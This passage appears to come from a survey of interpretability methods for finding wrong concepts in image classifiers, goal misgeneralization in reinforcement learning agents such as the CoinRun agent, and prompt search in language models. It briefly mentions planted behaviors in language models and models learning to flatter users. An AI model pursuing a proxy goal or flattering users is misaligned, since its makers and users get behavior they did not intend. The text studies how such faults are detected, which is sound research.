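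Prototypes might do better, because a prototype of the affected class could show the tag even if nobody had a photograph containing one or thought to test for it. But participants who were warned and shown heatmaps still gave the faulty model a 3, which suggests that people may fail to act on a visible clue even when they have a reason to look for it. The blurred background would be even harder to notice. The heatmaps and concept scores did poorly at revealing it even when the researchers tested for it directly, and a person could easily mistake blur in a prototype for a side effect of how the picture was made.

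### Generated pictures or photographs

Two experiments tested a more basic skill, predicting how a feature inside a network will respond. Both used Inception-V1 and the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and neither tested class logits.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference pictures that activated a feature very strongly or very weakly. People then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the feature strongly. They were right 82% of the time with generated reference pictures and 92% of the time with reference photographs. Guessing would give 50%. With reference photographs, they were also more confident and, when right, almost four seconds faster. With only one reference picture, the rates fell to 65% for generated pictures and 73% for photographs.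 People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

These rates are close to the best people could do, because one of the two new photographs was always among the most activating and the other among the least. The test also favors photographs as references, because they came from the same collection as the new pictures. Photographs would lose that advantage on inputs that such a collection lacks, such as a feeder without a bird.

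The main argument for generated pictures is that they isolate the cause of a response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with two copies of a photograph. They covered part of each with a square, placing it where it reduced the feature's activity most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the feature more.

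| Reference pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Generated | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the important part | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Generated pictures were therefore no better than photographs at showing the cause, and only seven points better than having no pictures. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time without seeing any reference pictures. The researchers took the test themselves and scored only slightly higher than the other participants, so lack of effort or skill doesn't explain the low scores.

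These experiments are evidence against the idea that people can generally tell from a generated picture what caused a response. However, large squares are a crude way to isolate a cause, and people did much better on some features than on others. The 2017 method also did badly in the survey of planted associations, so better pictures might give better results.

### False alarms

People can also see flaws that aren't there. The survey of planted associations could not measure how often this happens, because every question about a picture included a real trigger among its options. No participant saw pictures from a network without a planted association and had the option to answer that nothing was wrong.

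Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag to pictures and measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the simplest type of heatmap scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. Anyone using these heatmaps to look for the fault would have suspected the network that ignored the tag at least as much as the one that relied on it.

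Prototypes can mislead in a similar way, because the method that generates them can add details that don't affect the classifier. Even when a picture clearly shows an object and raises the logit, the cause may be a pattern that people don't notice. Casper and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for natural pictures that have the same effect. Natural pictures can be ambiguous too. For example, SNAFUE returned pictures that could make the network classify photographs of a redbone, a brown dog breed, as a vizsla, another brown breed. The pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could say which of these mattered.

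Testing each suspicion on new images guards against false alarms, but a few images may not be enough. A fork made the network in the survey output "cicada" only 30.8% of the time, so three photographs of forks would produce no error about a third of the time (0.692³ ≈ 0.33). With ten photographs, that chance falls to 2.5%. Similar photographs without the feature also help, because if the network makes the same errors on those, something else is causing them.

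### Fewer features to look at

One way to make the viewer's task easier is to change the network so that there is less to inspect. In a ResNet50, the final weighted sum for each class uses all 2,048 features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this final step with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class. They kept the features themselves and chose new weights β by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty:

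λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σ β_j² + α × Σ |β_j|]

The second sum pushes a weight to exactly zero if it contributes little. A larger λ removes more features, and α sets the balance between the two sums.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The features with the largest weights also became a much better guide to the network's behavior. With only the ten largest weights per class, the new version was 69.8% accurate, compared with 58.5% for the original.

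To test whether this helps people, Wong and colleagues showed them five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and three photographs. They then asked which photograph the network gave the highest probability for that class. People were right 63% of the time with the new final layer. With the original layer they were right 36% of the time, and guessing would give 33%, so seeing a few of a class's features barely helped them with an ordinary network.

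In another test, people looked at photographs from two classes that activated the same feature. They described what the photographs had in common and marked whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. They found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the new final layer. The researchers then edited some photographs to add patterns that people had marked as surroundings. Adding a chain-link fence could make the network output "ballplayer", and water could make it output "snorkel".

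These edits sometimes fooled the original network too. The new final layer is a different classifier, so a fault in it only suggests that the original may have the same fault. A test on text gave a better idea of how often such faults carry over. A model for detecting toxic comments had been trained further to stop it from treating mentions of identity groups as toxic. The features in its new final layer suggested that it now treated these mentions as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the version with the new layer classify them as harmless 74.4% of the time, and the original 62.2% of the time.

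### Naming the concept automatically

BEE, a method from Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, needs no one to look at pictures and produces a list of words. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared:

1. Start a classifier whose weights for each class are CLIP's numbers for the class name, then train it on the dataset. The weights drift toward whatever helps to predict the class.
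2. Write captions for the training pictures with another model, and extract words and phrases from them.
3. Use a language model and a dictionary to remove everything related to any of the classes.
4. Score each remaining concept c for class k:

   s = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c)

   where w_k is the list of weights for class k and M(c) is CLIP's list of numbers for the concept.
5. Sort the scores and keep the concepts before the point where the curve levels off.

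The subtraction removes concepts that suit every class. In an invented example, "firemen" matches "fire truck" at 0.30 and the class it matches least at 0.05, for a score of 0.25. "Outdoors" matches "fire truck" at 0.28 and the class it matches least at 0.24, so it scores only 0.04.

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the concepts that BEE found for ImageNet. For each, they generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept, and checked the pictures by hand.

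| Animal | Added concept | Animal recognized, before and after | Wrong class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% to 5.3% | Fire truck: 0% to 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% to 0.9% | Crossword: 0% to 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% to 10.6% | American lobster: 0% to 37.2% |

Some of the drop in recognition may have occurred only because the animal shared the picture with something else, but that would not explain why the network so often chose one particular wrong class. Other networks trained on ImageNet also had trouble with the pictures of peafowl and firemen. A ResNet50 recognized the peafowl in 30.1% of them, and a large vision transformer in 55.9%. The three examples don't show how many of the concepts on BEE's lists cause errors.

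BEE can work even when the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. The researchers removed every bird on the wrong background from the Waterbirds training set. An ordinarily trained classifier then got 43.2% right in the worst group. Training it to rely less on BEE's concepts raised this to 57.9%, while doing the same with random concepts unrelated to the classes gave 46.6%.

The method cannot identify anything that the captions leave out. A caption might mention a bird feeder, but it is unlikely to mention compression artifacts. The filter in step 3 also requires the same judgment as looking at a prototype, which is deciding what belongs to a class.

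*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that examines a network's internal features. For each feature, the method collects about 30 photographs that strongly activate it, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP embeddings. A person supplies two lists of descriptions for a class, one of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. The program matches each feature to the lists and calculates how much the feature contributes to the class. A person inspects the features that match neither list.

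This last step can reveal unsuspected concepts. For the class "ox", some of the unmatched features responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which all appear with oxen in the training photographs. The researchers then examined 26 ImageNet classes and found that the network used some spurious or background feature in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

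If every class relies on such features, finding one is only weak evidence that the network will make errors. Dreyer and colleagues tested this for "ox" with generated pictures that contained no ox. When a picture showed only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person, its ox logit was nearly always lower than that of a real photograph of an ox (an AUC above 0.98), so each feature looked nearly harmless on its own. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

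SemanticLens was also used on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The network treated reddish skin and bandages as evidence against melanoma, and rulers as weak evidence for it. Disabling the 40 of 512 features that matched such concepts helped little. Adding a red tint to pictures of other skin conditions still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%. Only retraining the network on pictures with added artifacts greatly reduced its sensitivity to them, so other features probably carried the wrong concepts too.

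## Looking for the wrong goal in a reinforcement learning agent

A program that learns from rewards may become skilled at its task, such as playing a video game, and still pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Generated pictures have helped people find a few such faults. But a prototype of a goal is harder to define than a prototype of a class, and the highest-scoring state can look the same whether the agent learned the right goal or the wrong one. The best evidence so far comes from putting the agent in situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute require different actions.

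### Rewards, policies and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a state (for example, one frame of a game), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible, usually with a discount for later rewards. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

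V(s) = the average of r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward after t steps and γ is slightly below 1. If a coin is worth 10 points, the agent is certain to reach it in 100 steps, and γ is 0.999, the value is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.

Many agents have two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the value of each state. These estimates guide the actor's training. Other agents estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest estimate.

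### When an agent learns the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for an agent trained to maximize a reward R. The failure occurs if the agent's environment changes and the agent then gets little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward function R is exactly right, and it differs from two other problems. An incompetent agent also gets little reward in a new environment, but it doesn't do anything sensible there. An agent with a badly specified reward scores highly on R, but R doesn't capture what its makers wanted.

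To make "appears to optimize" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The test compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first is its probability if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals with weights η(R). The second is its probability if the agent is following some arbitrary rule d. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first assumption than the second. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal pursuit to a policy that went to where the goal had been during training. It gave 0.0674 to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers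 judged the goal from the agent's behavior in their other experiments.

Their main example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went skillfully to the end. New levels from the training generator would not have revealed this, because they also have the coin at the end.

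The agent still gets the coin fairly often, since the coin may lie on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent partly pursues coins.

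Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was also enough to make the agent pursue it more reliably.

The proxy goal (one that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere) can be to collect objects rather than to reach a place. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of those keys.

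### What a prototype of a goal would be

An image classifier has a logit for each class, but an agent has no output that corresponds to its goal. One substitute is the state to which the critic assigns the highest value. In CoinRun, this state would very likely be at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's output for 950 images with and without a coin. They found that the value was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

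A picture of the wall would correctly suggest that the critic had not learned to value coins, but it would be misleading about the agent's behavior. The critic gave the highest value to states just before the end wall, yet when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's proxy goal was the wall, and the actor's was to keep moving right. No single state can show a goal like that, because it is a direction.

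One could instead search for the state in which the actor is most likely to press "right". That would show when the agent moves right, but not what it is moving toward.

### The coin and the wall

A value-maximizing state can also be ambiguous when the actor and critic agree. Suppose a critic adds 0.1 to a state's value if a coin is present and 0.9 if the end wall is present. The table compares this critic with one that has the weights reversed and one that gives value only to a coin next to a wall.

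| State | 0.1 for coin, 0.9 for wall | 0.9 for coin, 0.1 for wall | 1 only if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wall only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Coin only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three critics give their highest value to the same state, the one with both the coin and the wall, so a perfect search would return the same prototype whether the goal was nearly right or badly wrong. The picture of a dumbbell with an arm is ambiguous in the same way. Only states with one of the two objects show which object matters.

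The state that the critic values most does reveal a feature with a negative weight, because that state leaves the feature out. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a CoinRun agent, gives a toy example in which the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well in training, but the second critic would give its highest value to a coin without a wall.

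A useful probe therefore has to generate states that separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training. The agent's makers know that the coin is the intended goal, so they can exclude coins and search for the highest remaining value, even if they don't suspect the wall. For the first critic in the table, this search finds a bare wall with a value of 0.9, nearly the overall maximum. For the second, the highest value it finds is 0.1. DASH used the same kind of exclusion to search for pictures in which a model wrongly detects an object.

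The actor may not follow the critic, so someone still has to put the agent in the generated situation and watch what it does. A generator that learned from the training levels may also be unable to draw a wall without a coin, because those levels contain no such wall.

### Generated states

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) first tried ordinary activation maximization on an agent that plays Atari games. The resulting images looked nothing like the games, even with blurring, penalties on sharp changes, and random shifts and rotations. They therefore trained an image generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's play and searched among the images the generator could produce.

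Ordinary generators tend to leave out small but important details, such as the ball in Pong, so the researchers gave extra weight to the parts of each frame that most affect the agent. To test their generator, they had agents play from its copies of the frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with the original frames, −8 with copies from an ordinary generator and 14 with copies from theirs. But in another game, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with their generator, so its copies still lacked something the agent uses.

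Their search can look for several kinds of state, such as those where even the best action has a low value or where the best and worst actions differ greatly. It revealed a flaw in an agent that plays Seaquest, a submarine game. The researchers generated states in which each action had a high value. For every action, some of these states showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, even though the only sensible action then is to go up. When they watched the agent play, it died mostly from suffocation. This flaw looks more like a missing skill than a wrong goal.

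The driving experiment is a closer example of an agent learning the wrong goal. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated 16 states in which the agent expected little reward. These states included other cars and red lights, but no imminent collisions with people. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how bad it is to hit someone. When they moved it to a simulator where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, it ran people over.

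The researchers' prediction was correct, and they made it before they had seen the agent hit anyone. But they based it on something missing from the generated states, which is weak evidence. The generator, like the agent, had learned from scenes with careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw a collision whatever the agent had learned. Generating states for an agent trained with careless pedestrians would have helped to rule this out, if that agent's generator still learned from the same careful scenes. The generated states differed from the closest training frame in about a quarter of their pixels on average, so they were not copies, but this doesn't show that the generator could separate things that always appeared together.

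### Generated behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for faults before there is an agent at all. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model, which predicts how a person would score a piece of behavior. It generates short sequences of states and actions, asks the person to label them, retrains the model on the labels, and repeats. Each generated sequence τ is the solution of

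maximize J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) measures how realistic the sequence is and λ is the weight given to realism. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which favor sequences that

- have a high predicted reward, to find behavior that the model wrongly considers good;
- have a low predicted reward, to check what it considers unsafe;
- cause the most disagreement among several reward models trained on the same labels;
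- differ most from the sequences that the person has already labeled.

A sequence with a high predicted reward is a prototype of the learned goal, and such sequences exposed an error in one test. The task was to move across a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. In the first examples, good states were above and to the right of neutral ones. The first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, well past the goal, so the model had learned something like "farther up and to the right is better". After the user labeled these states as neutral, the high-reward queries moved into the goal region.

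ReQueST's final agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods were limited to queries about behavior in the training environment. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

However, the user was a program that knew the true rewards, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the error. The high-reward queries also weren't essential for correcting the error. Performance in this task fell when the researchers removed the queries based on disagreement, but not when they removed any one of the other three kinds.

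The coin and wall example suggests why disagreement between reward models may be so useful. Two models with opposite weights both score the state with a coin and a wall at 1.0, so querying that state doesn't distinguish them. They score a lone coin at 0.1 and 0.9, which makes it one of the most informative states to ask about. But if every model has learned to rely on the wall, they all agree about the lone coin, so a search for disagreement won't favor generating it. Models in an ensemble trained on the same data can easily share such a fault.

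The best weight for realism depends on the task. In the navigation task, ReQueST needed a weight of λ = 0 because the training environment rarely reached the important states. In a car racing game, fully realistic sequences worked best, and unrealistic ones could be hard for a person to interpret. Someone looking for a wrong goal therefore needs sequences that are unrealistic enough to separate the coin from the wall but realistic enough for a person to judge.

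### Summaries of behavior

Another approach is to show people a selection of what the agent actually does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these selections as policy summaries. A widely used method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the most important states from simulated play and shows each one with the moments before and after it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance as

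I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is large when a wrong action would cost a lot of reward. Whenever the simulation reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state replaces it. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead, which keeps some less important states for variety.

According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), such summaries have helped people understand what agents can do. But they could easily miss a wrong goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent stands at the edge of a lava pit, where the best action has a value of 9 and the worst a value of 0, for an importance of 9. Later it passes a coin in the middle of the level. If it has learned only to reach the end, going on might be worth 9.0 and turning back 8.8, for an importance of 0.2. The summary would include the lava and leave out the coin, because importance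 is calculated from the agent's own value estimates, and the moments that reveal its error get low scores.

*I Don't Think So* points out a related weakness. The summaries of two agents can look alike because the agents act alike in the states that are important for both, even if they act very differently elsewhere. The paper proposes showing people the states where the two agents choose different actions. This could work well for CoinRun if one agent had been trained with some randomly placed coins, because the two would act differently whenever a coin was out of the way.

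*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS with a breakdown of the expected reward by source. In a game with several sources of reward, this could show which one accounts for the expected reward of an action. It would not help in CoinRun, where all the reward comes from the coin. The breakdown would attribute the critic's high value at the end wall to the coin even if the critic had never learned to detect coins.

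### Policies that people can read

If a policy is simple enough, a person can read it instead of looking at examples. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, and each path through the tree ends in an action. The trees have about 50 nodes on average. Earlier methods often trained a neural network and then copied its behavior into a tree, but the copy could behave quite differently from the original. SYMPOL trains the tree directly, so people can read the same policy that the agent uses. The critic can still be an ordinary network, because the agent doesn't need it after training.

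Marton and colleagues used this to find a fault in an agent trained on DistShift, a small grid world with a goal and lava. The agent did well in training, but its tree showed that it had relied on a shortcut instead of learning the task, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. They then retrained it on randomized layouts. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents the same case as an example of detecting goal misgeneralization. By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, though, an agent that gets stuck may be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

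The main limitation is that the inputs must be meaningful on their own. A tree with tests such as "is the square ahead empty?" is easy to understand, but one that tested the brightness of single pixels would not be. Developers also have to train the agent as a tree from the start, much as they have to design a ProtoPNet from the start.

### Feature visualization on a CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues tried to generate pictures for the features inside their CoinRun network, trained for about 2 billion steps. Beyond the first layer, they got only "featureless clouds of color". Random shifts, penalties on extreme colors, different objectives and more varied artwork in the game did not noticeably help. They believe this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability, so the network can recognize objects from small arrangements of pixels. This method works in the game but behaves unpredictably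 across all the pictures that a search can reach.

Selecting examples from real play worked much better. The researchers recorded the network's activity on a few thousand frames, combined its channels into fewer features, and displayed the image patches that most activated each feature. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to long walls.

They confirmed the buzzsaw feature by editing the network to ignore it. The share of levels in which the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the same edit for the coin and wall features would be a good way to measure how much each contributes to the agent's behavior, and would not require new levels.

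Hilton and colleagues suspect that features become readable when training is varied enough that the network has to generalize. To test this, they trained two agents on each number of levels, and two researchers judged whether the agents' features made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
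| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgments were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Readable features don't imply a correct goal. All 100,000 levels had the coin at the end, so an agent could have a clear coin feature and a clear wall feature and still rely on the wrong one. Varying the layout helped the agents handle new layouts and made their features easier to read, but an agent can learn whether the coin or the wall matters only if the coin's position relative to the wall also varies.

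### Testing behavior in new environments

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents in situations that separate possible goals. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, then trained 96 of them on another object. They tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts.

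Nothing in training had determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These scores are a kind of global explanation of an agent's goal, derived entirely from behavior.

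Agents generally followed shape more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a smaller experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preferred feature therefore seems to depend on the particular objects and training, so it is risky to guess an agent's goal from general tendencies.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value depends on the weights of its features. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the weights of its features equally until they add up to a fixed target, say 4. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with a weight of 2 for red and 2 for cross. If it then trains on a black cross, cross already provides 2 of the required 4, so the weights of black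 and cross each rise by only 1.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The second agent values red more than black, although its latest goal was black. The shared feature has grown stronger, leaving less for the new one to contribute. Brown and Young observed all these effects in real agents. Their full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 adjustable numbers in total for the 298 agents in their larger dataset. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two.

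A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture the effect of order. The experiments also used only one type of network and one type of maze, with a single training run per agent. A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose the colors and shapes in advance. If an agent had learned to go to the upper right corner, as one of Langosco and colleagues' agents did, scores for objects would not have identified that goal.

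### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a search that doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy goal. It is based on regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level θ and the result that policy π gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. Ignoring the discount, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, so ordinary training can raise its average by at most 0.01. But its regret can be as high as 1 in a level where the cheese is elsewhere.

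*Minimax regret* training tries to minimize the agent's regret in the worst level instead of maximizing its average reward. While the agent learns, another program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains it on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will favor levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if levels that separate the goals are rare enough in ordinary training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can come within any given margin ε of the best average performance. By contrast, they show that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret falls at most ε short of the best average performance on any mixture of the levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.

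In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and estimate the regret. In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal with 1%, and some with even less. But in a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible result from the agent's past results, which was misleading because the agent rarely did well in the levels that mattered. The method worked well when it was given the true best result.

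The adversary also has to be able to produce the right levels. A method that only replays levels from the training generator can't move the cheese if the generator never does. A method that edits levels can still keep the agent from learning the wrong goal, if its edits can move the cheese. The reward has to be correct in these unusual levels too, which is easy to ensure for cheese in a maze but harder for a car among pedestrians.

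Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the high-regret levels for training, but a person could also inspect them for signs of a wrong goal. Some of these levels would probably just be difficult mazes, so the person would also have to watch the agent. A mouse that wanders needs more skill, but one that goes straight to an empty corner has learned the wrong goal.

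## Looking for the wrong concept in language models and reward models

Methods that resemble class prototypes have exposed wrong concepts in reward models, which score text roughly as people would. They have had less success with language models. In one model, internal features helped explain a fault researchers already knew about. In a comparison of tools for finding planted behaviors, such features helped far less than getting the model to write more varied text. Text has one advantage over pictures, because a computer can try every possible one-token reply and find the one that scores highest. The main difficulty is that many worrying behaviors appear only in particular contexts.

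### What could serve as a prototype

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and calculates a logit for every token that could come next. GPT-2 and GPT-3 each have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each is in a sense a classifier with 50,257 classes. The prototype of "dog" would be the text that makes the logit for "dog" as high as possible.

These classes are a poor match for the concepts people worry about. The word "dog" can sensibly follow countless texts, so it is hard to say what a wrong prototype for it would look like. A model may also learn to flatter its users, but no single token represents flattery.

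A reward model is closer to a classifier because it gives one score to a whole reply. The reply it scores highest is a prototype of what it has learned to treat as a good answer. Researchers can also look for the texts that most activate a feature inside a language model, much as they collect images for the features of an image classifier.

### Searching for a prompt

Activation maximization on images changes each pixel a little at a time. Tokens can't be changed gradually, since there are no intermediate tokens between "dog" and "cat". Trying every prompt is also impossible, because there are about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

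Jessica Rumbelow worked on this problem before she helped develop Prototype Generation. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) presents prompt search as the text version of feature visualization. It motivates the method with the example of a goldfish detector whose prototype shows only water, which would reveal that the detector had learned the fish's surroundings. The method searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings can be changed in small steps, so the search follows the gradient. A penalty and some direct corrections keep each embedding close to that of a real token.

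The main discovery came from clustering the embeddings, not from the prompts themselves. When Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to the center of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of these strings were also among the tokens closest to the center of the whole vocabulary. ChatGPT could not repeat them, and answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". A version of GPT-3 responded to some of the strings with insults.

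They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, which left a few thousand suspect tokens. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 still caused trouble. They judged 241 of these to be harmless confusions, such as completing "ysics" to "physics", and 133 to be truly strange. They tentatively suggest that the strings were common in the web text used to choose the vocabulary but rare in the more carefully selected text used to train the models.

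Nobody had suspected this fault, so it is an example of finding something unexpected by looking inside a model. But the models had probably learned almost nothing about these tokens, which is different from learning a wrong concept. Researchers found the tokens by mapping the embeddings and testing the entire vocabulary.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search among real tokens instead of moving through the space between them. They look for the prompt t that maximizes

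f(t) − λ × (average of −log p(token | the tokens before it))

where f(t) is the activity of the chosen feature or logit, p is the probability that a language model gives each token of the prompt, and λ is the weight given to fluency. The method works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of λ.
2. For every position, use the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would raise the objective, and keep the 512 most promising.
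3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a promising one.
4. Calculate the actual objective for all 256 copies, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one, so that the search doesn't stay stuck.

The gradient gives only candidate replacements, because using it assumes that small steps are possible. Step 4 is necessary because a candidate may turn out to be bad.

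The search for "dog" maximized the gap between the logit of "dog" and the highest logit of any other token. The researchers rejected prompts that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated the word. The table shows some results for Pythia-12B, an open language model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, and about 40 is typical for 12-token pieces of its training text.

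| Prompt | Lead of "dog" over the next-best token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine" followed by fragments of words and code | 4.62 | 18,840 |

A person can understand the second prompt and learn from it, for example, that "your" raises the score for "dog" more than "a" does here. The last prompt scores much higher but is almost unreadable. Pictures involve the same trade-off between scoring high and being easy to understand.

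The search also often misses the maximum. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one neuron, and the highest activity found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. So it is doubtful that any one run finds the highest-scoring inputs, which is the first premise of the argument for prototypes.

The second premise, that these inputs show what drives the model on ordinary ones, did not fully hold for this neuron either. When its activity was above 5, the text almost always contained phrases such as "for example". But many other kinds of text could raise it to 5, and someone who saw only the top prompts would miss them. The search did find that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the neuron, which would otherwise have required scanning a large collection of text.

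Fluency remains a problem in newer work. *ADAPT* (2026) examines whether penalizing unnatural text helps the search avoid poor local maxima full of gibberish. Stronger penalties made the search worse over the whole set of features tested. *ContextBench* (2025) offers a standard set of tasks for finding fluent prompts that activate a chosen feature. It recommends sparse autoencoder features as targets because they are more precise than neurons.

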